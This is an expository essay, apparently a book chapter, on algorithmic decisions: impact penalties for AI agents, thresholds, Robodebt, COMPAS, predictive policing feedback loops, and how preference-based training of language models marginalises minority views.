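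Designers of AI agents can choose a better default than doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats carries no penalty by comparison. Following the road would be a more sensible default, but someone has to choose one for each kind of task. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals that are relevant to the job. An agent that has learned to handle vases and to clean would then avoid breaking things and making a mess. This gives up part of the method's appeal, which was that designers didn't have to know what mattered.

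Designers also have to choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. In the gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the session and the agent's ability to achieve anything else, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the agent's total for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative. Turner and colleagues propose starting with a cautious agent and lowering λ until it does something useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method adjusts λ while the system runs, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one. People still have to decide which outcomes are bad, and the agent needs a safe action to fall back on.

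The most direct way to allow wanted changes is to reward them. The robot breaks eggs because its designers made the reward for an omelette larger than the penalty. But this works only for changes the designers thought of in advance, and they added the penalty because they couldn't think of everything.

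## What is lost when a person is judged by what is probable?

Ofqual's model gave the lowest-ranked pupil a failing grade because one in twenty pupils at his school had failed the subject in earlier years. Many people would object to this even if he probably would have failed the exam. They may object to how officials turned the probability into a decision, thinking that they gave too little weight to the harm of wrongly failing a pupil. Or they may object to where the probability came from, thinking that other pupils' results are no evidence about him.

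### From a probability to a decision

Suppose an official must decide whether to accuse a benefit claimant of fraud, and the evidence puts the probability that she is guilty at p. He can make two mistakes. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, here accusing an innocent person, and N the cost of wrongly not acting, here missing a fraud. If correct decisions cost nothing, accusing her has an expected cost of (1 − p)W and leaving her alone has an expected cost of pN. Accusing her is better when (1 − p)W is less than pN, which rearranges to

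p > W ÷ (W + N)

If a false accusation and a missed fraud are equally bad, the threshold for accusing someone is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. A claimant whose probability of fraud is 0.7 would be accused under the first threshold but not the second, although the evidence about her is the same.

The rule also works in reverse, so every threshold implies a value judgement about the two errors, even if nobody made it deliberately. A department that acts when the probability of fraud reaches 0.6 treats a false accusation as one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud, even if it chose 0.6 because that produced as many cases as its staff could handle.

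The New York bail study showed that a model could rank defendants better than judges did, but not how risky a defendant must be before a court should jail him, as Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to find that threshold by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk score can identify people who pose such a risk. Other survey methods might give different answers, but if these are even roughly right, much of the argument over who ranks defendants best is about people whom courts should release anyway.

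The formula also uses the same W for everyone, but a week in jail may do little harm to one defendant and cause another to lose her job and her flat.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme did not assess how probable a debt was. The Department of Human Services proposed it to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, going back to the financial year 2010–11. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it began in 2015 and relied heavily on *income averaging*. The department divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as her income for each fortnight. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the department then calculated debts from the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits.

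In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while she claims. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the government withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. She was entitled to the full A$500 because she earned nothing in those fortnights. But the scheme averages her annual income of A$19,500 to A$750 a fortnight and calculates that she was entitled to only A$200. It therefore finds an overpayment of A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$3,900. She owes nothing, and she did not earn A$750 in any fortnight of the year.

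The social policy professor Peter Whiteford, who analysed data that the Department of Social Services had given the commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Many people who need a benefit for part of a year need it because their income has changed, so the assumption was least reliable for the people the scheme applied it to.

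Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual appeals, but the scheme continued. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised by averaging against Deanna Amato was invalid. The government began refunds in 2020. A class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021, added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

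In July 2023, in a passage of the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that Albanese quoted, Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and wrote that it had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". SBS reported that she recommended higher welfare payments instead of a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up.

Robodebt used no statistical model. A good model that estimated the probability of a real debt would have done less damage, because it would have rated many cases as doubtful and officials could then have asked for payslips before sending a bill. Robodebt's fault was to treat a rough guess as a fact and leave the recipient to disprove it, perhaps with records from years earlier.

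### Evidence that depends on the person

A payslip and a yearly average are both evidence of what someone earned in March, but they are different kinds of evidence. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain the difference in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In one of her examples, a taxi injures a woman at night, and one company runs six in ten of the taxis in town. The probability that its taxi hit her is 0.6, which seems enough to win a civil case. Yet most people think a court shouldn't make the company pay on that evidence alone. They are more willing to rely on a witness who reports seeing a taxi in the company's colour, even if such witnesses are right only six times in ten.

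Thomson's explanation is causal. If the witness is right about the taxi's colour, he reports it because a taxi of that colour hit the woman, but the company's share of the taxis would be 60 per cent whoever hit her. Similarly, the payslip for a fortnight in March exists because of what the recipient earned then. Her average would be A$750 whichever 13 fortnights she had worked, so it can't show whether she was working while she claimed.

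Predictions are harder to fit into this account, since a tenancy that fails next year can't have caused anything in this year's file. But Thomson also counted evidence that helps to cause the fact, such as a motive for a crime. By that test, an applicant's rent arrears could be individual evidence that she will lose her tenancy, but her postcode probably isn't. A program optimised only for accuracy will use both, and will give the postcode more weight if it predicts better.

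### One person, many groups

Suppose a new applicant to the invented housing office has a steady job and was once evicted. Among the office's past tenants, 85 per cent of those with steady jobs kept their tenancies, compared with 45 per cent of those with an earlier eviction. Only six tenants had both, and four of them kept theirs. The applicant's chance could be 0.85, 0.45 or 0.67, and each figure is correct for a group she belongs to. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

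*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, an essay on Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas, helps to show why better statistics don't remove it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) shows that once we judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction for a person depends only on the rate in the group that shares her data. Take a common score, the squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. In a group where the outcome happens at rate q, the average score is

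q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The error is smallest when p = q, so everyone in the group should get the same number. The second term, q(1 − q), is the error that remains when they do. Before the calculation starts, somebody has already determined the groups by deciding which facts to record.

One common answer is to use the narrowest group for which reliable figures exist. With unlimited data, a finer division would never make the best average score worse. But six tenants are too few to rely on, and if the office keeps adding facts, eventually no past tenant will match the applicant. A statistical model avoids this by using data from people who resemble her in some respects, and its designers have to choose which respects count. Two equally accurate models can therefore give her different chances. If those chances fall on opposite sides of the threshold, she could lose the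 flat because of a modelling choice that has nothing to do with her.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge, who had a report with COMPAS scores rating Loomis a high risk, gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The developer had warned against using COMPAS for sentencing. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, find the case puzzling because the usual complaints may not apply. Loomis might have received the same sentence without the scores, and he is White, while the program appears to disadvantage Black defendants. They still think the court wronged him by judging him in a way he couldn't understand or challenge.

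On one account, a decision fails to respect people if it uses a procedure they could not reasonably endorse, given how reliable it is, whether it holds them responsible for things outside their control, and how much is at stake. Defendants assessed with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, answer questions about how old they were if their parents separated and whether a parent or sibling was ever jailed. A defendant such as Loomis might accept these questions from someone arranging drug treatment for him, but has good reason to reject them from someone setting his prison term.

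Rubel and colleagues see a similar wrong in how American schools have scored teachers. Tennessee required schools to evaluate teachers on pupils' test results, even teachers whose subjects had no test. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, so their evaluations used the school-wide average. When those averages fell from the best possible score to the worst, Wagner lost her bonus and Braeuner lost her chance to be considered for tenure, although observers still rated their lessons as excellent. Rubel and colleagues call this *herding*, meaning that a system groups together people it ought to treat separately. In Houston, the school district refused to correct a mistake in one teacher's score because a new analysis would cost money and might change everyone else's scores. A court there held that teachers had been denied a fair procedure, but Wagner and Braeuner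 lost their case.

Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence and had instead been sentenced as a member of a high-risk group. Wisconsin's Supreme Court agreed that a sentence based on the risk score alone would violate that right, but upheld his because the judge had given other reasons. His complaint is weaker than Wagner's. Her score would have been the same however well she taught, or if she had not taught at all. His depended partly on his own record and answers, and only the weights given to them came from data about other people.

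The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence about people is general in this sense. A judge who concludes from the file that Loomis is dangerous is relying on her beliefs about men with similar histories. Even Thomson's witness is useful only because people who see a taxi in that kind of light are right more often than not. If so, nobody can be judged purely as an individual, and we can only choose whether the generalisations we use have been written down and tested.

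Schauer seems right about this, and his argument rules out any claim to a judgement free of statistics, but it doesn't refute Thomson's distinction. We trust payslips because they are usually accurate, which is a generalisation, but the recipient's payslips would still have been different if she had worked in other fortnights. The reasonable part of the claim to individual treatment is that an institution should use evidence that varies with what the person did, let her see and answer it, and look further when the decision could ruin her. However, a caseworker who wants to assess household E individually has to ask a lot of intrusive questions.

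*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different doubt about appeals to respect. It argues that predicting people's behaviour doesn't necessarily disrespect their agency, and that people accept some tools that treat individuals as predictable while rejecting others. Policing software that forecasts crime by neighbourhood doesn't assess individuals, yet many people find it more troubling than some tools that do. One reason the paper considers, which is close to Wagner's complaint about her score, is that the software relies on historical data and so would keep forecasting crime in an area whatever its residents did now.

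### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises a whole category of systems, whereas objections like these usually come up after a particular system has gone wrong. Systems in this category use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and the prediction is then used to make a decision about that individual. This definition excludes Robodebt, because it applied a hand-written rule to past income, and neighbourhood policing software, because its decisions concern places.

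They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that were still in use and had serious consequences. The eight predict pre-trial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, creditworthiness, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. (The medical one is the American program that used cost as a stand-in for illness.) Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws that they think recur across the category:

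| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A prediction doesn't show what would help | A student who may drop out because she is moving to another city gains little from tutoring |
| The target misses the construct | A hiring tool measures a flight attendant's performance by whether she stays a year |
| The model meets people unlike those in its data | Some courts use a national risk tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data |
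| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS does about as well as a formula with two inputs |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones |
| People can't contest the result | A glitch distorted some child maltreatment scores, and the families never knew |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement |

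Better engineering can reduce some of these problems. For example, experiments can show which students benefit from tutoring. But they take years and have to be repeated in each new setting, while vendors sell the tools as cheap and ready to use. Proper appeals need staff, and paying them uses up the savings from automation. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that are supposed to justify them, and that developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say that the concerns cause the category "to fail on its own terms".

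The evidence does not fully support the argument. They assess eight cases for seven flaws and rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for life insurance. They attribute this to secretive companies and a lack of research, which may well be true, but missing information can't establish that a tool has a flaw. They also chose the eight cases for their severity, so these may not represent the other 39.

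A more serious objection is that officials and written rules have most of the same flaws. Judges also predict arrests without knowing what would help a defendant, and few can be audited. A tool could have all seven flaws and still jail fewer people for the same amount of crime. Wang and colleagues accept that a system's legitimacy depends partly on the available alternatives, but they compare the tools mainly with what their developers promised.

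Some patients die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit from it. Kleinberg and other economists propose using predictions of who will die to reallocate these operations. If Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, gave the riskiest 10 per cent of operations to lower-risk patients, it would avoid 10,512 futile ones. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived past the year, nearly four out of five of those turned away. Someone else would get each of those operations, so the number of people who benefited would rise. An economist can reasonably call this an improvement, but one of the 38,533 can reasonably object that she has been left in pain for the sake of a stranger because of a model with 3,305 inputs that she can't check.

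Individual prediction may also be less useful than its cost suggests. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues that compares choosing individuals for aid with choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods or schools. In the model, choosing individuals did better only when inequality between units was low and the budget was high. Otherwise, an agency could do at least as well by helping a poor district without scoring anyone in it.

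Wang and colleagues suggest two other replacements, a partial lottery and a short list of categories. The lottery draws at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and using it means admitting that nobody can tell those people apart. American authorities used categories when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, putting health workers and older people near the front of the queue. A ranking by risk of death might have saved more lives, but it could not have rewarded nurses for the danger they had accepted. People could also remember the categories, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come.

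### Is fairness a property of algorithms?

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, later went further and questioned whether it makes sense to call an algorithm fair. An algorithm's error rates describe the software, but what happens to people depends on the whole institution, including the officials who use the score and the options they have. Narayanan therefore considers it a category error to infer justice from error rates alone.

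He asks us to imagine that COMPAS had made as many errors for Black defendants as for White defendants. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score they couldn't challenge. A bias audit would find nothing wrong. A German investigation found that one hiring tool gave much higher scores to the same video when journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. A tool like that could treat every group equally and still be useless, and it humiliates applicants who have to perform for it.

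Sometimes the disparity comes from how judges use a risk score, which testing the score cannot reveal. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within a single county, the two groups gained about equally.

Audits are still worth doing, though Narayanan's point is a good reason not to stop there. Comparing equally scored Black and White patients revealed a fault in the American health program, and a new target removed most of it. Narayanan grants that such successes exist but says they are few. He also accepts that error rates are useful for diagnosis, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how much effort should go into them compared with, say, a right of appeal.

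### Decisions that create their own evidence

A prediction can look accurate because people acted on it. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how a seemingly accurate forecast that someone is at high risk of unemployment can become self-fulfilling. The reverse happens with pneumonia, where a forecast of low risk can mislead doctors deciding which patients need urgent care. Wang and colleagues give a likely reason from a similar hospital model. It learned that asthma patients were less likely to have to return to hospital, because hospitals had often put them in intensive care. If a doctor withheld that care because of the low score, the prediction would become false.

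In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use a score to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The program has no direct measure of maltreatment, so one outcome it predicts is whether a child will enter foster care within two years. A high score leads to an investigation, and the investigators may recommend foster care. If they do and the child is placed within two years, the score is counted as correct.

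The best-known simulations concern policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. The police have one patrol, which finds five offences a week wherever it goes, and a program sends it to the district with more recorded crime. After ten weeks the records show 61 offences and 10. The first district now appears to have six times as much crime as the second, and each week's patrol seemed to confirm that it had more.

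In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm from PredPol, a policing software company, to drug offences recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as White ones, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When they assumed that police found 20 per cent more offences wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those places rose further. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proved that this kind of feedback loop can occur whatever the true crime rates are, and proposed giving less weight to offences that police find in places they were already likely to visit.

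These results depend on what goes into the records. If residents of both invented districts report eight offences a week and the program counts only those reports, the totals after ten weeks are 91 and 90, and the loop disappears. PredPol said that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. Leaving them out doesn't guarantee accurate data, because people in some districts may distrust the police and report less. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018), a randomised trial in Los Angeles, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days with the software's forecasts and days with human analysts' forecasts. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. The trial compared the software with existing police practice, so both could be equally unfair.

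An institution can break a feedback loop by sometimes acting against its own predictions. The police could patrol a few places at random, and the housing office could give one flat in ten to an applicant like F. This will sometimes waste a patrol or a flat. Acting against a prediction is much harder to justify when deciding whether to leave a child in a home rated as dangerous. For scarce goods like housing, a partial lottery would make these exceptions automatically, because some applicants with low scores would get flats and the office would find out how they managed.

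## Do language models favour the typical answer over minority values?

A language model continues a passage the way similar passages went on, much as a risk score rates a person by what happened to similar people. Its training can use frequency as a proxy for value at two stages, neither of which measures how much an answer matters to the person reading it. The model first learns to predict text, which makes common phrases likely. Developers then adjust it using people's comparisons of its answers, which favours the answers chosen most often.

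### Learning to predict text

In the first stage, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose 80% of the texts that compare time to something compare it to a river. A well-trained model will give "river" a probability of about 0.8. Other comparisons will still appear one time in five if the program picks words at random according to these probabilities, but never if it always picks the most likely word. An opinion held by a fifth of writers can vanish in the same way, even though the model correctly learned how common it is.

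Picking an answer at random preserves an opinion's share of the training text, which may differ from its share of the population. People who publish little have little influence at this stage, even if there are many of them.

### Turning comparisons into scores

In the second stage, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score u. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

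P(A beats B) = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88 per cent. Training estimates the scores from the choices. If A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, A's lead is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.41.

This makes sense for one person who is slightly inconsistent, but developers pool the choices of many people who want different things. Suppose 60 raters would each gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the other 40 would each lose 10. If they all choose what suits them, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and ranks first. Yet giving everyone A instead of B would cause a net loss of 340 (60 × 1 − 40 × 10 = −340). Neither answer's score would change if the 40 each lost 1,000.

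*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a company trains a chatbot to advise American pupils on applying to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers benefit slightly, but some poorer pupils never find out about a grant that would let them afford college.

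### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of evenly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which corresponds to a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen over the other answers.

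With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule. With three or more, the result depends on which other answers raters see. Suppose the developers add an answer C, which everyone ranks below B but the 40 rank above A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
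| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

B now ranks first, although A still beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counts. It happens to help the minority here, but only because of how people ranked C. If everyone had ranked C last, A would have stayed first with a score of 0.80.

The 60 could also put A back on top by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. An organised group of users might do this, though someone paid by the hour to compare answers probably wouldn't bother.

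Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, however many there are, because the raters' choices don't reveal whether the 40 lost 10 or 0.1. But pooling does rank answers by average benefit when people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer, so it may work well for questions on which people differ only by chance. They also don't think strong feelings should always prevail, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

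The example assumed that raters never choose against their own interests. If they instead followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gains and losses as differences in score, the 60 would choose A only 73 per cent of the time and the 40 would almost never choose it. A would win about 44 per cent of comparisons and rank second. People who care little choose less consistently, which gives the reward model some information about how strongly they feel.

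*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how well a model can serve people on average when it is trained on their choices between pairs of answers. A method's *distortion* is the best attainable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case. The parameter c measures how consistently people choose what is better for them, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below about c/2. At c = 10, users could therefore get only about a fifth of the attainable benefit. The standard method's distortion is at least about c, and it can grow exponentially with c when developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they usually do.

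An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. It stays at about c/2, which improves the worst case, but it would still choose A with the consistent raters in the two-answer example, because most of them prefer A.

### From a narrow lead to near-certainty

A lead of 0.41 for A seems small, but the developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best result under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(u/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose A and B started out equally likely. If β is 1, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. (Pushing further can also make answers worse by the raters' own standards, which is the over-optimisation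 discussed earlier.)

Raters may add to this by preferring whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the more helpful-looking answer was also the one that a model trained only to predict text found more likely. It tended to be. They express this as

score = true value + α × log(probability in the original model)

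and estimate α at 0.57 with one model's probabilities and 0.65 with another's. Any α above 0 makes the trained model favour what was already common. If two jokes are equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, a joke that the original model preferred by 60 to 40 would appear about 94 per cent of the time. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average likelihood of each word or part of a word, while the formula uses whole answers.

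Equally correct answers may still differ in quality. Familiar wording is often easier to read, and a rater who rewards it for that reason isn't biased. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raters prefer typical answers than that this preference is entirely a mistake.

### Do models all give the same answers?

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a story, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers compared the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

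In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ, and now describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs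 also had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though some sameness remains beyond that.

In their own check of 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues still found the river in 80.5 per cent of metaphors about time. Whether that is too many depends on how often people use the same metaphor, which is at least as old as Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

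In at least one field, a comparison shows that models' work is less varied than people's. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching materials written by teachers and by models. Even after attempts to increase variety, the leading models' texts were 66.2 per cent more alike than human ones in wording and 27.3 per cent more alike in embeddings. Further training hardly changed the kinds of exercise the models produced. Two of nine types of mathematics task made up 96 per cent of the models' problems.

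Metaphors are not values, though, and people who dislike the river metaphor lose little when a model uses it. Jiang and colleagues' ratings are more relevant to minorities. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely on answers that divided people. Some of this drop is probably statistical, because scores are harder to match when average ratings lie close together. But a developer who trains a language model with such a reward model will rely on its scores most for answers that divide people, where they are less reliable.

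### Where the variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original text-predicting model's variety.

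| Stage | "Think" version | "Instruct" version |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on comparisons | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss of variety happened before it was trained on comparisons. Its example answers came from only two other language models, while the Instruct version also learned from a wider range of sources. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in another family of models writing poems, where variety fell from 45.4 to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, and then to 10.8 per cent after training on comparisons. Raters' preference for the familiar therefore can't explain most of the loss in either case, unless the people who chose the example answers shared that preference.

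Variety fell especially steeply on prompts about contested topics, by 78 per cent in the Think version. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring lost opinions, but the Think version's answers still tended to contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or just incoherence. The Instruct version's answers mostly stopped contradicting one another.

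Some of the variety that language models lose in training is not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, though the share varied widely. Counting only correct answers left 38 per cent of the loss on a set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, trained models produced much more uniform stories, but a model acting as judge chose them over the original model's stories more than 97 per cent of the time.

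Other results don't fit a general decline. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) summarises a study by Shypula and colleagues, in which models trained on preferences wrote programs with less varied wording but more varied meaning, mainly because more of the programs worked. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output was more varied than the human texts it was supposed to match, and that further training could correct either too much or too little variety.

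### A cheap remedy

Users can recover some variety by asking for it. In *verbalized sampling*, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks for five answers and the probability of each. Creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with this method as when the user asked for one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave the jokes 3.01, up from 1.83.

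But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities added little or nothing to asking for many answers. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model avoid repeating itself.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The answers' embeddings spread further apart, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

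Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem on their own. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the only such change they tested was stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. Still, prompting has a limit where values are concerned. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name American states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That is much better than repeatedly naming California and Texas, but it restores the frequencies from the first stage of training, so an opinion that few people write about stays rare.

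### Four ways to make room for minorities

Researchers use the term *pluralistic alignment* for training that treats disagreement among people as something to represent. The example with 60 and 40 raters helps to compare the options, here for 100 users with the same gains and losses:

| What the model does | Total effect compared with giving everyone B |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone A, as pooling suggests | −340 |
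| Gives each user A with a 60 per cent chance | −204 |
| Gives everyone B, to protect the worst-off group | 0 |
| Gives every user the answer that suits them | +60 |

The second row matches the population's preferences exactly but still gives poor results, because the 40 often get an answer that harms them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes such mixtures as a way to keep variety over repeated use, particularly in creative work, but they are less suited to financial advice.

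Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people disagree, or that the raters were following different instructions. They tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25.1 per cent of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

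This caution does more harm when the disputed answer is a good one. Information about the Pell Grant also divides raters, so a developer who lowers the score of every divisive answer may remove it again. The ranges come from comparisons, so they still can't show that the 40 lose ten times as much as the 60 gain.

To protect the worst-off group, developers can train a separate reward model for each group and choose the answer with the highest minimum score across groups. In the example, this means B. The rule can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose everyone gives B the same score, while A scores 10 points higher for 99 people and 1 point lower for one person. If that person forms a group of their own, the rule still chooses B. Developers also have to decide which groups count and put their scores on a common scale, which comparisons within a group don't provide. A group that exaggerated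 its losses could then control the outcome.

A model that gave each user the answer they needed would get the highest total in the table. But few users give enough feedback to train an individual reward model, so personalisation methods assume that people's tastes combine a small number of common patterns, and estimate each person's mix from a handful of choices. These estimates will sometimes be wrong. If the system misjudged one user in ten in both groups, the total would fall from 60 to 14. If it misjudged more than about 13 per cent of each group, giving everyone B would produce a higher total.

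Personalisation also requires information that users may not want to share. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) avoids the need for individual data by building a reward model for each country. The method trains each model on choices where the country's raters disagree with a general reward model, but gives divergent preferences less weight. The country's model may serve a person who disagrees with most of her compatriots no better than the general one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model told about a user's background may respond with a stereotype of the user's group instead of what its members prefer.

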